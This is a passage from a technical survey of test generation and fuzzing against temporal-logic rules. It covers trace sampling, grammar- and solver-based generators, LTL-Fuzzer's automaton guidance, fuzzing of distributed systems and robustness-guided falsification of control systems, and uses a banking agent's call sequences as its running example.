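Choosing each call at random does not make all finished traces equally likely. A call that leads to few possible traces is as likely to be chosen as a call that leads to many, so each trace in the smaller group appears more often.

The banking example is small enough to calculate. After `login` and `verify_identity`, the session is always in one of two situations. If no log entry is due, the agent can verify again, which changes nothing, or make a transfer, after which an entry is due. If an entry is due, the agent can write it, verify, or make another transfer. Let c(n) be the number of ways to complete the session correctly with n calls left and no entry due, and o(n) the number when an entry is due. Then

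c(n) = c(n−1) + o(n−1)

o(n) = c(n−1) + 2·o(n−1)

with c(0) = 1 and o(0) = 0. For a session of ten calls, eight remain after the login and the first verification, and c(8) = 610.

An even draw would therefore return each of the 610 traces with probability 1/610, but random choice with backtracking favors some traces over others. To produce the trace that only ever verifies, and so satisfies the response rule vacuously, the generator must choose `verify_identity` over `transfer` seven times in a row (the eighth call is forced), which has probability 1/128. A trace that makes a transfer first, then verifies six times and writes the log entry last has probability 1/2 × (1/3)⁶, or 1/1458. The generator is about eleven times as likely to produce the first trace, which tests nothing about logging, as the second, in which the agent goes longest before writing the required log entry.

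The same counts can correct the imbalance. With eight calls left and no entry due, 233 of the 610 completions begin with a verification and 377 with a transfer, so the generator should choose a transfer about 62 percent of the time instead of half the time. This also prevents dead ends, because a call with no completions gets probability zero.

Hardware designers face this problem when they simulate a chip with random inputs. *On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)* (2020) describes a small system with seven traces that no choice of transition probabilities at each state can make equally likely. The paper also shows that sampling traces uniformly is at least as hard as sampling the solutions to a Boolean formula uniformly, so a method that is fast on every system is unlikely to exist. Its method stores the counts in compact decision diagrams. It computes them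 for runs of one step, two steps, four steps and so on, so traces of N steps need only about log₂ N diagrams.

*Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* counts traces of systems whose components run side by side and synchronise on one kind of event. For r components and traces of length n, the counting takes on the order of r·n⁴ operations but is done only once. Generating each trace then takes time proportional to n². Counting is harder for tools such as a bank's, because their state includes balances and customer records and the number of distinct states can be enormous.

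Testers do not always want even sampling, though. Kirschner and Soremekun (2025) illustrate this in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* with a small program that crashes if its second number is zero. They learn from sample inputs how often each digit occurs and invert these frequencies, so that rare digits become common. A generator using the inverted frequencies finds the crash, while one that imitates the samples does not. Their system, FDLOOP, runs the program on each batch of inputs, keeps the input that best serves a chosen goal, such as causing errors, and learns new frequencies from it. On 20 open-source programs, it did better than all five rival generators in 86 percent of settings. A generator of compliant traces could use feedback in the same way, for example by favouring choices that leave an obligation open for longer.

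### Asking a language model for the traces

A language model can write the traces directly. This requires no search code, and the sessions it writes are likely to resemble ones a customer would want. Song and colleagues object that models invent calls, supply wrong arguments and overlook temporal dependencies. They also expect models to repeat the most likely sequences and miss unusual ones.

To test the point about variety, they prompted GPT-5-mini to write diverse programs under the same constraints as the fuzzer. They compared 40 traces from each method in each of the three domains, and the model's traces contained fewer distinct pairs of adjacent calls in every domain. The comparison covers one inexpensive model from 2025 and one way of prompting it, so it is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. The two methods could also be combined, with a model proposing the next call and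 the precondition check and the monitor accepting or rejecting it as they do a random one.

### Handing the whole trace to a solver

A solver can choose all the calls in a trace together. In answer set programming, the user writes down what counts as a solution, and a general-purpose solver finds sets of facts that fit. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) uses this to generate traces for Declare, a business-process language whose rule templates include precedence and response. The program requires exactly one of 15 activities to happen at each time point and the trace to satisfy a given rule. Each solution is one trace of the requested length.

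The user can change one setting to generate traces that violate the rule instead. For each rule, the researchers generated 1,000 traces, half compliant and half not. They also required both of the rule's events to occur at least once, which removes vacuous traces. If the bank's tester applied this condition to four-call sessions, it would exclude the session of repeated verifications and leave only `login`, `verify_identity`, `transfer`, `log_transfer`.

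A solver considers all positions in a trace at once, so it never fixes `archive_records` first and then tries a million endings. But it can respect the preconditions of real tools only if the tools are also described in logic. In MANTRA, a language model writes that description, and much of the system's effort went into checking it. Song and colleagues decided against symbolic execution, a related technique that derives such constraints from program code, because it would have needed substantial manual adaptation.

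### Grammars with semantic constraints

A grammar can also generate call sequences, and for the bank's two rules it needs no search at all:

```
session ::= login | login verify_identity settled
settled ::= (end) | verify_identity settled | transfer due
due     ::= verify_identity due | transfer due | log_transfer settled
```

A generator starts from `session` and keeps replacing each rule's name with one of its alternatives until it reaches the end. Every session it can produce is valid and compliant, because the only way to finish after a transfer is through `log_transfer`. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (Crump, Turcotte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best generators of this type turn each rule into compiled code and produce millions of inputs per second.

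Ordinary grammars are inadequate when one part of an input has to agree with a distant part. Programming languages have many such requirements, such as declaring a variable before using it. This is a precedence rule with an argument, because the declaration and the use must concern the same variable. The bank needs the same kind of rule when the agent must verify the customer whose account the money comes from.

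ISLa, a generator from the CISPA research centre in Germany, adds logical constraints to a grammar to express such requirements. For the bank, a constraint could read:

for every transfer t there is a verification v such that v comes before t and customer(v) = customer(t)

*Electronic Appendix to "Input Invariants"* (Steinhöfel, 2022) describes special predicates for conditions that are awkward to write in logic. A programmer writes each predicate's solving procedure in Python. ISLa passes the constraints to the SMT solver Z3.

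The approach is expressive but can be slow. *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (2024) reports trying ISLa on part of a compiler's input language with 25 operations. The researchers wrote two constraints, one requiring each name to be defined before it is used and one forbidding a second definition. When they asked for more than ten inputs, the solver often stalled indefinitely, and they had to switch the constraints off to generate 24 of the operations. A graduate student also spent several days debugging the constraints. The researchers use this experience to argue for their own tool, but papers on ISLa's successors report similar difficulties.

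FANDANGO, also from CISPA, replaces the solver with an evolutionary search. It starts with a population of random inputs that fit the grammar, scores each by how well it meets the constraints, and keeps the best. It then regenerates parts of these inputs or swaps parts between them, and repeats this until some input meets every constraint. Constraints can be arbitrary Python code, because the search only has to evaluate them. Crump and colleagues report that FANDANGO is a thousand times as fast as ISLa on common grammars.

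They also found that FANDANGO tends to produce trivial solutions. When they asked it for tables in which every row has the same number of fields, it returned only tables with a single row or a single column. These satisfy the constraint much as a session without transfers satisfies the logging rule. When they required exactly three rows and three columns, FANDANGO took more than ten seconds to produce each valid table.

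Their own version, FANDANGO-RS, compiles the grammar into Rust, which makes it 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. It also scores constraints separately instead of combining them into one score, and keeps any input that no other input beats across those scores. An input that makes progress on one difficult constraint can therefore survive even if it does badly on others. On a subset of the C language, FANDANGO-RS produced 877 valid and varied programs per minute. The same fast implementation produced none with a single combined score, which suggests that a better measure of progress can matter more than speed when rules interact.

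*Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) extends FANDANGO's search to exchanges between communicating programs, which resemble the sequences of calls that an agent makes. A grammar specifies the order of messages and which party sends each one, while constraints cover the contents, such as length fields and checksums. Every mutation produces another exchange that the grammar permits, so the search can concentrate on the contents. In a banking trace, the grammar would ensure that a log entry follows each transfer, and the evolutionary search would look for matching customers and amounts.

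### Fuzzing a model to obtain valid tests

An ordinary greybox fuzzer can generate rule-abiding traces if reaching the desired behaviour counts as covering new code. *Property-oriented Model-Based Testing With Fuzzing* (Huang, Krafczyk and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a simplified controller of a car's turn signals and emergency lights. One requirement is that the controller switches off all lights immediately when the battery voltage leaves the 10 to 15 volt range.

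Engineers first draw a model of the controller and mark which parts of it implement each requirement. A program then works out which situations the tests should cover. The voltage might fail with both lamps lit, only the left lit, only the right lit, or neither lit, so this requirement needs at least four tests for failures during normal operation. For each situation, the program writes an LTL formula describing a scenario that the test has to reach, whereas LogiSafetyGen's formulas describe rules that a trace must never break. The simulated controller follows the requirements because its code comes from the model that implements them.

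Two further programs turn the model into a C++ simulation and the formula into an observer, a monitor that runs inside the simulation. The fuzzer, LibFuzzer, supplies random bytes, and each group of three bytes becomes one input to the controller. The first byte sets the lever, the emergency switch and the ignition, the second sets the voltage, and the third sets the time until the next input. This translation produces only permitted values, so every string of bytes yields a valid sequence of inputs. After each cycle of the simulation, the observer records how far the scenario has progressed. When the scenario is complete, the observer runs code that is reached only then, and the fuzzer stops and saves the sequence as a test.

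The feedback matters because random inputs rarely stay within useful limits. The second byte gives a voltage from 0 to 20, and only about 28 percent of its values fall in the permitted range. Ten permitted voltages in a row would occur by chance about three times in a million attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer can keep a sequence that switches the lamps on, because it runs new code in the simulation, and then mutate that sequence until the voltage fails at the right moment.

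The observer also stops a simulation before it has used up the remaining bytes if no continuation can complete the scenario. This is equivalent to pruning on a permanent violation, and Huang and colleagues report that it made the fuzzer significantly faster. Unlike LogiSafetyGen's search, the fuzzer can reconsider an early choice without first trying every ending, because a mutation can change any input in the sequence.

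To their surprise, Huang and colleagues found that for models of medium complexity the fuzzer could generate the tests without an SMT solver. They tried this on only one simplified controller, so their results do not show how far the method scales. As an exercise, they also wrote the controller's requirements directly in LTL. Even this small system took dozens of formulas, several of which needed auxiliary variables to record when a light had started flashing, and they concluded that most engineers in industry would find such specifications too hard to write. In their method the engineers never see the formulas, but they have to build a correct model first. The tests then run on the real controller, and a second program generated from the model calculates the expected outputs and compares them with the actual ones at every step.

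## Steering a program towards a broken rule

Meng and colleagues' LTL-Fuzzer takes the source code of a C or C++ program and one rule in LTL, and searches for an input that makes the program break the rule. It tracks an input's progress towards breaking the rule, much as the observer in Huang and colleagues' simulation tracks progress towards a scenario that engineers want to test, but it runs the real program instead of a simulation.

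### An automaton for the violation

Their worked example concerns Pure-FTPd, a file server on which an administrator can limit how much each user stores. If a quota is active and a user exceeds it, the server must eventually send a notice. Write *a* for the event that activates the quota, *o* for the event that exceeds it and *n* for the notice. The rule is then

¬◇(a ∧ ◇(o ∧ □¬n))

The part of the rule after the first ¬ describes a violation, in which the quota is active, the user exceeds it, and no notice ever follows. LTL-Fuzzer negates the rule, which leaves only that description, and turns the result into a Büchi automaton.

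An ordinary finite automaton accepts a trace if it ends in an accepting state. A Büchi automaton reads endless traces, which have no last state, so it accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For the negated quota rule, with one event at each position, three states are enough:

| State | What has happened | Events that let it stay | Way forward |
|---|---|---|---|
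| 0 | nothing relevant yet | any | to state 1 on *a* |
| 1 | the quota is active | any | to state 2 on *o* |
| 2, accepting | the user is over quota and has had no notice since | any except *n* | none |

The automaton may stay in state 1 when *o* occurs, so it can read the same trace in more than one way. If the server sends its notice, the reading that had reached state 2 ends. Another reading, still in state 1, can move to state 2 when the user exceeds the quota again. A server that sends the first notice but not the second therefore still breaks the rule.

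The automaton only reads events, so the program has to produce them. The tester links each event to places in the source code, with a condition on the program's variables where necessary, and the compiler inserts instructions there to record the event. These links matter as much as the formula, because if the server can send the notice from two places and the tester links only one to *n*, the fuzzer will report violations that never happened.

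### Extending an input one event at a time

The automaton's current state determines which event would bring a violation closer. In state 0 that event is *a*, so LTL-Fuzzer targets the code linked to *a*. It does this with directed greybox fuzzing, a technique used by the fuzzer AFLGo. The technique estimates how far the code that each input executes is from the target, then generates more mutations of the inputs that come closer.

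Once an input produces the target event, LTL-Fuzzer saves the part of the input up to that event, called a prefix, together with the automaton state it leads to. Later inputs start with this prefix and vary only what comes after it. The slides by Meng and colleagues trace the process for Pure-FTPd, with letters standing for pieces of input:

| Saved prefix | Automaton state | Target | New input | Events | Saved next |
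|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | *a* | xxxy | a | xxx, state 1 |
| xxx | 1 | *o* | xxxzy | a, o | xxxz, state 2 |
| xxxz | 2 | *l* | xxxzww | a, o, l | xxxzw, state 2 |
| xxxzw | 2 | *l* | xxxzwzz | a, o, l, l | violation reported |

The automaton stays in state 2 when *l* occurs, because *l* is not the notice. When *l* occurs a second time, the fuzzer can infer that the notice will never come.

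Saving prefixes can greatly reduce the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose a random continuation has a one in a thousand chance of producing each of three required events. A fuzzer that must produce all three in one attempt would need about a billion attempts on average, while one that saves a prefix after each event would need about three thousand. Ordinary coverage feedback gives some of the same benefit, but only if the events cause the program to run new code.

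### Choosing which prefix to extend

After a while the fuzzer has many saved prefixes and has to decide which one to work on. LTL-Fuzzer scores each prefix as

f = l_s/(l_s + l_a) + 1/l_i

Here l_s is the number of steps from the automaton's initial state to the state the prefix has reached, l_a is the number of steps from there to an accepting state, and l_i is the length of the prefix. The first term rises from 0 to 1 as the prefix gets closer to a violation. The second term favours short prefixes, which take less time to replay.

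The two terms can favour different prefixes. A prefix of length 10 that has taken two steps, with one to go, scores 2/3 + 1/10, or 0.77. A prefix of length 2 that has taken one step, with two to go, scores 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83. The fuzzer ranks the short prefix higher, although the long one is nearer to a violation.

How often a short prefix outscores one that is a step ahead depends on the number of steps in the automaton. With three steps, each step adds 1/3 to the score, so only a prefix of length 1 or 2 can do this. With ten steps, each adds only 1/10, so any prefix of length less than 10 can. If length is counted in bytes, even a single FTP command is too long to outscore a prefix that is a step ahead in a three-step automaton, and the second term then mainly ranks prefixes in the same state.

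The score also ignores progress within the accepting state. If each letter in the Pure-FTPd example counts as one unit, the prefix xxxz scores 1 + 1/4, or 1.25. The longer prefix xxxzw scores only 1.2, although it has produced the first *l* and needs only one more.

### How a repeated state stands in for an endless run

The quota rule is a response rule, so no finite part of an open-ended run can prove that the server broke it. LTL-Fuzzer gets around this by looking for a program state that repeats.

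Suppose a client sends the input *u* followed by *v*, and the server is in the same state before and after *v*. If the client sends *v* again, a deterministic server will do what it did the first time. The client can keep sending *v* forever, so the finite test shows what would happen in the endless run *u v v v* …. Computer scientists call such a run a lasso, with *u* as the rope and *v* as the loop.

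For the endless run to be a violation, the automaton has to repeat as well. Write pᵢ for the program's state at position i and qᵢ for the automaton's. LTL-Fuzzer needs two positions i < j such that

pᵢ = pⱼ and qᵢ = qⱼ, with an accepting state at some position from i up to j

The automaton then passes through the accepting state once per round of the loop, which meets the Büchi condition. Precedence rules do not need this step. If a transfer comes before any verification, the automaton for the violation enters an accepting state it can never leave.

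A program's full state includes all of its memory, which is too much to store at every event. A fuzzer can instead store and compare hashes, which are short numbers computed from the memory. But two different states occasionally have the same hash. With a 32-bit hash, the chance of at least one such collision is about 1 percent for 10,000 recorded states and about 69 percent for 100,000. A collision could make the fuzzer report an endless loop when the program had actually reached a new state.

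Comparing only part of the state is riskier, because the fuzzer can report a loop where there is none. For example, a server might count oversized uploads and send a quota notice after the third. A fuzzer that leaves out the counter will record the same state after the first and second uploads and report that the notice never comes, even though the next upload would trigger it. Leaving out too little causes the opposite mistake. If the recorded state includes a clock, no two states are ever equal, and the fuzzer cannot detect any loop.

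*Liveness Checking of the HotStuff Protocol Family* (2023) addresses this problem in protocols that let several computers agree on a common sequence of decisions. It also compares partial states, because recording the entire state of complex software is impractical. However, it treats a repeated partial state only as a sign of a possible loop. If the required event is still outstanding throughout the suspected loop, the checker verifies that the loop is real before reporting a violation.

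Even a real loop may not be caused by a bug in the program. If the network never delivers a certain message, a correct server can wait forever. Liveness checkers often exclude such cases by accepting only fair loops, in which nothing that could happen is postponed forever. The HotStuff checker omits this test and reports any lasso it confirms, so developers must judge whether the conditions that produced it are realistic.

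### What the oracle and the guidance each contribute

Meng and colleagues first tested LTL-Fuzzer on 14 properties that real programs were known to violate. They took the violations from the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. They compared LTL-Fuzzer with methods including a version of AFL that had the same LTL oracle but no guidance from the automaton, and model learning, which infers a state machine from a program's responses and passes it to a model checker. They ran each method ten times per property, for up to 24 hours a run.

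| Method | Violations found, out of 14 | Mean time in hours |
|---|---|---|
| LTL-Fuzzer | 14 | 1.91 |
| Same oracle, no automaton guidance | 12 | 6.57 |
| AFLGo | 5 | 17.08 |
| Model learning and model checking | 2 | 24 |

The first two rows use the same oracle, so they isolate the effect of guidance. With guidance, the fuzzer found two more violations and its mean time fell by a factor of 3.4. Part of that speedup comes from the two violations that the unguided fuzzer missed. If each miss counts as the full 24 hours, the unguided fuzzer averaged about 3.7 hours on the 12 violations it found. LTL-Fuzzer took less than 27 hours on all 14, so it averaged at most 2.2 hours on the same 12. Guidance therefore also saved time on the violations that both found, though less than the overall averages suggest. It did not help on four bugs that were easy to trigger, presumably because random mutation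 soon produced the right events.

The oracle seems to matter more for the number of violations found. AFL with the oracle found seven more than AFLGo, although AFLGo can steer towards a chosen place in the code and AFL cannot. This comparison isolates the oracle's effect less well because the tools also differ in steering. Still, it suggests that a tester with an ordinary fuzzer would gain most of the extra violations by adding a monitor, and that the automaton would mainly speed up the search.

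All 14 properties came from known flaws, so whoever wrote the formulas knew which events to look for. In a second experiment without this advantage, Meng and colleagues took 50 properties from network protocol standards and checked whether existing software obeyed them. LTL-Fuzzer found 15 previously unknown bugs, 12 of which received CVE numbers. This is stronger evidence that the method is useful in practice.

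### Fuzzing the logic software

Much of the work with temporal formulas relies on LTL solvers, programs that decide whether any trace can satisfy a formula. For example, ARTEMIS's search for a trace that separates two readings of a requirement is a satisfiability problem. *SpecBCFuzz* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2024) therefore fuzzes the solvers themselves, using formulas as test inputs.

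Random formulas make poor tests because a solver can often decide them after looking at a small part. Carvalho and colleagues look for formulas whose answer depends on rare traces, and they illustrate the idea with a pump in a mine. One goal requires the pump to run whenever the water is high, and the other requires it to be off whenever there is methane:

□(high_water → pump)

□(methane → ¬pump)

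A controller can satisfy both goals as long as high water and methane never coincide. Requirements engineers call the formula ◇(high_water ∧ methane) a boundary condition. It is unsatisfiable together with both goals but satisfiable with either goal alone. A solver therefore has to consider every part of the combined formula to get the answer right.

SpecBCFuzz first computes 346 boundary conditions for 25 published specifications. An evolutionary search then mutates each specification while keeping it close to the original, so that the old boundary conditions are likely to remain relevant. The search measures closeness by the number of edits to the text and by an estimate of how many traces satisfy each version. SpecBCFuzz then joins each mutated specification to a boundary condition to form a test.

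These tests have no list of correct answers, so SpecBCFuzz compares solvers with one another. If one solver returns "satisfiable" for a formula and another returns "unsatisfiable", at least one is wrong. SpecBCFuzz also runs the same solver repeatedly to see whether its answer changes, and compares successive versions of a solver to find cases where a newer one is much slower.

The search produced 368,716 formulas that triggered bugs, in 18 of 21 configurations of four solvers. That number overstates the variety of the faults, because thousands of similar formulas may trigger the same one. The kinds of fault are more informative:

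- Aalta and PLTL gave wrong answers.
- Ten configurations of NuSMV, Black and Aalta crashed.
- NuSMV and Aalta sometimes gave different answers to the same formula on different runs.
- Seven versions of Black, Aalta and PLTL had large slowdowns.

Every configuration had a detected bug except the three that used NuSMV's method based on binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical functions. Carvalho and colleagues call this method currently the most robust solver. But comparing solvers would miss a mistake that they all share. The results also cover only satisfiability solvers, not the software that turns a formula into a Büchi automaton, so they do not show that LTL-Fuzzer's verdicts are wrong. For a rule with a short formula, a tester can guard against such errors by running the monitor on a few traces whose verdicts are obvious, such as the four banking traces.

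### When the order of events depends on the network

LTL-Fuzzer works on sequential programs, which do one thing at a time. In a distributed system, several computers exchange messages, and the order in which they arrive can determine whether a rule holds. The tester then has to explore the timing of messages and failures as well as the inputs. This is especially hard in storage systems. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (Wang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes ordering failures that arise from small variations in timing, cause no crash, and stay hidden until something reads the data.

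Meng and Roychoudhury, who also worked on LTL-Fuzzer, addressed this problem with George Pîrlea and Ilya Sergey in *Greybox Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (2023). Their fuzzer, Mallory, is built on Jepsen, a widely used tool that disrupts a running system with random faults, such as crashed computers and broken network links, and then checks the results.

One example is a bug in Dqlite, a distributed database. A server requests to leave a cluster of five, and the leader copies this change to only one other server before the network splits. That server takes a snapshot and discards older log entries, including the last configuration the cluster had agreed on. The leader crashes, the remaining servers elect a new one, and the server with the snapshot has to undo the change. It looks for the previous configuration, which no longer exists, and an assertion in the code fails. Each of these events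 is harmless alone. Jepsen did not find the right combination in 24 hours, while Mallory found it in 8.68 hours.

Mallory records the events on each computer and the messages between them, and works out which events must have happened before others. Every run of a distributed system gives a different record, so rewarding every new record would mean rewarding every run. Mallory therefore reduces each record to a summary of the order between kinds of events. It gives a high reward to a fault that leads to an unfamiliar summary, and uses Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, to choose the next fault. For instance, if repeated requests to leave the cluster stop producing new summaries, Mallory becomes more likely to try a network failure.

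In 24 hours, Mallory reached 54 percent more distinct states than Jepsen. It found 22 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed 18 and Jepsen could detect only four. Unlike LTL-Fuzzer, Mallory looks for any new order of events and does not target a particular rule. This suits testers who do not know which order will cause trouble, but a tester with one important rule to check may spend much of the search on orders unrelated to it.

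A fuzzer can also use a formal model of the system to decide which orders are worth exploring. Engineers often write such models when they design a protocol, for example in the specification language TLA+, but seldom use them for testing. ModelFuzz, presented in *Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (Gulcan, Ozkan and colleagues, 2024), runs the real system on a schedule of messages and crashes, translates the events into actions of the model, and records which model states they reach. If a schedule reaches a new model state, ModelFuzz keeps it and mutates it by swapping two messages or changing which computer crashes.

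A small example shows the benefit of measuring coverage by model states. A worker and a terminator must both register before a manager accepts requests. After a request, the manager tells the worker to execute it and the terminator to shut the worker down. The program crashes if the message to clear the worker's memory arrives before the message to execute. Line coverage cannot distinguish a crashing run from a normal one, because both execute the same lines. Coverage based on message order counts four runs in which the request arrives too early as four new behaviours, although they all leave the system in the same situation. Coverage based on model states singles out the two runs in which the request gets through, and swapping the last two messages in one of these triggers the crash.

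ModelFuzz found 12 previously unknown bugs in two industrial implementations of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Only the model-guided search could find four of them. But ModelFuzz can only tell runs apart by differences that the model describes. Gulcan and colleagues acknowledge that bugs may lie in details the model leaves out, and suggest using ordinary code coverage afterwards to find the neglected parts.

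### Later tools that start from written rules or inferred ones

LTL-Fuzzer needs people to write the formulas and link their events to the code. Several tools from 2026 give part of that work to language models. *SemFuzz* (2026) extracts rules from RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols, and uses them to test servers from outside. In seven implementations, it found 16 potential vulnerabilities, of which ten were confirmed and five were new.

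*CornerCase* (2026) also uses a language model to extract constraints from RFCs and then write tests at or just beyond the limits of each one. Some of the bugs it found are ordering violations, such as mail servers that accept commands out of sequence. Developers acknowledged 26 bugs and fixed 18. Extracting the constraints first produced up to 22 times as many anomalies as asking the model for tests directly. But a test written for one constraint tries only the sequences the model wrote, whereas LTL-Fuzzer can keep extending a sequence until the program reaches a state that nobody anticipated.

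*Code-Augur* (2026) keeps the search but replaces the temporal formula with invariants, conditions that must hold whenever the program reaches a certain point. A language model infers the invariants from the code, and the system modifies the program so that the fuzzer can detect when an input comes closer to violating one. LTL-Fuzzer's automaton doesn't measure progress between its states. When an input violates an invariant, the system checks whether the program is defective or the invariant was too strong, and revises the invariant if it was too strong.

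An invariant describes a single moment, but it can express a precedence rule if the program records what has already happened. The bank could add a variable that becomes true when `verify_identity` succeeds, and assert that it is true at the start of every transfer. A fuzzer that can only check assertions could then search for a transfer that happens before verification. This approach does not work for the logging rule, which is a response rule.

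Temporal logic is also used to test web applications. Antithesis' *bombadil manual* describes Bombadil, a tool that explores a web interface on its own and checks properties as it goes. According to *There and Back Again* (2026), by Bombadil's lead developer, the tool's specification language is based on LTL, as was that of its predecessor, Quickstrom. Testers can also run Bombadil on Antithesis' platform, which reproduces a failed test exactly. This makes faults that depend on the order of events easier to diagnose, because developers can repeat that order. Both sources come from the tool's makers, and neither establishes how Bombadil's search compares with LTL-Fuzzer's.

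## Measuring how near a run comes to a violation

LTL-Fuzzer measures progress in events, which either happen or do not, but rules for physical systems are often about quantities. Suppose a self-driving car must always stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle in front. A monitor that reports only "satisfied" or "violated" gives the same verdict for a run in which the gap never falls below 50 metres and one in which it falls to 5.1 metres. A small change to the second run might produce a violation, but a search guided only by these verdicts cannot rank that run above the first, so the search is random until it finds a violation.

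The usual measure is robustness, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run violates it. Its size shows by how much. A search can then move towards zero by selecting runs with lower robustness.

### Robustness in signal temporal logic

Engineers usually write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL). Unlike in LTL, its basic facts compare measured values with thresholds, as in d > 5, and its operators can carry time bounds. For example, □[0,20](v < 120) requires a car's speed v to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds.

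Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas defined robustness for temporal logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2006), and Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler later developed it for STL. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t. Then:

- ρ(x > c, t) = x(t) − c, and ρ(x < c, t) = c − x(t)
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) is the larger of the two
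- ρ(□[a,b]φ, t) is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(◇[a,b]φ, t) is the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment satisfies it.

Suppose the car measures distances of 12, 8 and 6.5 metres. The margins over 5 metres are 7, 3 and 1.5, so the robustness of "always keep more than 5 metres" is 1.5. The robustness also shows how large the measurement errors can be without changing the verdict. Here, the rule would still hold if every measurement were wrong by 1.4 metres. If the last distance were 4.2 metres, the robustness would be −0.8.

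Response rules work in the same way. Take the rule that whenever a car is more than 2 metres from the centre of the road, it must be back within 2 metres after at most 20 time steps:

□(|d| > 2 → ◇[0,20](|d| < 2))

An implication is true if its first part is false or its second part is true, so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(|d| > 2) and ρ(◇[0,20](|d| < 2)). If the car is 2.5 metres out and gets no closer than 2.2 metres in the next 20 steps, these values are −0.5 and −0.2. The robustness is therefore −0.2, which means the car has broken the rule by 0.2 metres. The deadline also makes this rule easier to test than the bank's logging rule, because a violation is final after 20 steps and the tester does not need to look for a repeating state as LTL-Fuzzer does.

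### The falsification loop

Falsification is the search for an input that makes the robustness negative. The tool repeats four steps:

1. Propose an input signal, such as the position of a throttle over time.
2. Simulate the system with that input and record the trace.
3. Compute the robustness of the trace, and stop if it is negative.
4. Give the number to an optimiser, which chooses the next input.

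An input signal can change at every instant, so tools restrict its shape to avoid having to choose infinitely many values. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. One standard test in this category is a neural network that controls a magnet's height. The input is the height at which the magnet should float, a value from 1 to 3. In the stricter version of the task, the input takes three constant values over 40 seconds, so the optimiser has to choose only three numbers per simulation.

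Simulated annealing, a common optimiser, makes a small random change to the current input and keeps the new input if its robustness is lower. If the robustness rises by Δ, it still keeps the new input with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that falls during the search. For example, it keeps an input that raises the robustness by 0.5 about 61 percent of the time when T is 1, but less than 1 percent of the time when T is 0.1.

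### Where the search gets stuck

Robustness often stays the same when the input changes. If a new input changes the car's distances from 12, 8 and 6.5 metres to 9, 7 and 6.5, the car has come closer at two moments, but robustness is still 1.5 because the smallest distance is unchanged, so the optimiser detects no progress. Rules about discrete facts have the same problem. One ARCH-COMP requirement is that an automatic transmission must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, and a gear is either engaged or not.

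One remedy is to let engineers add their own measure of progress. ATheNA, a tool in the competition, takes a weighted average of robustness and a score that its developers write for each requirement. For the first-gear rule, the developers gave robustness no weight and rewarded inputs whose first three throttle values were close to 35, 0 and 50 percent. This didn't help much, since with the fixed input format ATheNA needed 86 simulations on average to break the rule, while random sampling needed 21.

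CRLFal, a new entrant in 2026, gives feedback during the run. It trains a neural network to choose the input piece by piece, and after each piece it estimates how much the system's latest behaviour contributed to a violation. It violated all ten transmission requirements in every attempt, with the average number of simulations ranging from 13 to 53. Random sampling was faster on the first-gear rule but never got the car's speed to 120 within 20 seconds, which CRLFal did after an average of 31 simulations.

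A second failure is the local minimum, an input that no small change improves, although a very different input would break the rule. For example, a car might come close to the vehicle in front under moderate acceleration, and slightly more or less throttle would widen the gap, but a burst of speed followed by late braking would cause a crash. Simulated annealing escapes some local minima by sometimes accepting a worse input, and many tools also restart from a new random input. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) uses a tree search to choose which region of the inputs to explore next and an ordinary optimiser to lower the robustness within that region.

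The scale problem arises when a formula mixes units. Another transmission requirement concerns the engine speed ω, in revolutions per minute, and the car's speed v:

(□[0,30] ω < 3000) → (□[0,4] v < 35)

A run breaks the rule if the car exceeds 35 in the first four seconds and the engine never reaches 3,000 rpm. The robustness is the larger of the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the car's peak speed in those four seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car at 30. The two values are 400 and 5, so the robustness is 400, and it stays at 400 if the car reaches 34 instead. The optimiser therefore works only on the engine speed, and the easiest way to reduce that is to barely touch the throttle, which also keeps the car too slow to break the rule.

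A tester could divide each number by the normal range of its signal, but would have to know that range. ForeSee, another ARCH-COMP tool, avoids comparing the two numbers by computing a number for only one part of the formula and using yes-or-no verdicts for the rest. It uses a tree search to test different parts and spends more time on the promising ones. On this requirement ForeSee needed 108 simulations on average, compared with 157 for random sampling and 305 for Ψ-TaLiRo, a widely used tool that searches on robustness. The comparison with Ψ-TaLiRo is not quite fair, because its search in the competition covered all ten transmission requirements at once.

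### Neural networks as controllers

Falsification does not require knowledge of how the controller works, so in principle it applies unchanged to neural network controllers, but the early results were poor. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on a set of systems with such controllers, with 30 attempts each. No algorithm was best in every case, and the approach failed on several of the systems.

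One possible reason is that robustness depends only on the behaviour of the car or magnet. Two inputs can have the same robustness even if one makes the network compute something it has never computed before in the search. *FalsifAI* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) therefore also measures which behaviours of the network the tests have covered. Ordinary neuron coverage counts how many of the network's units a test activates at least once. But a controller runs many times per second, and a unit that is active for an instant may have a different effect from one that stays active for two seconds. FalsifAI's eight coverage criteria include how long a unit stays active and how its activity changes over time.

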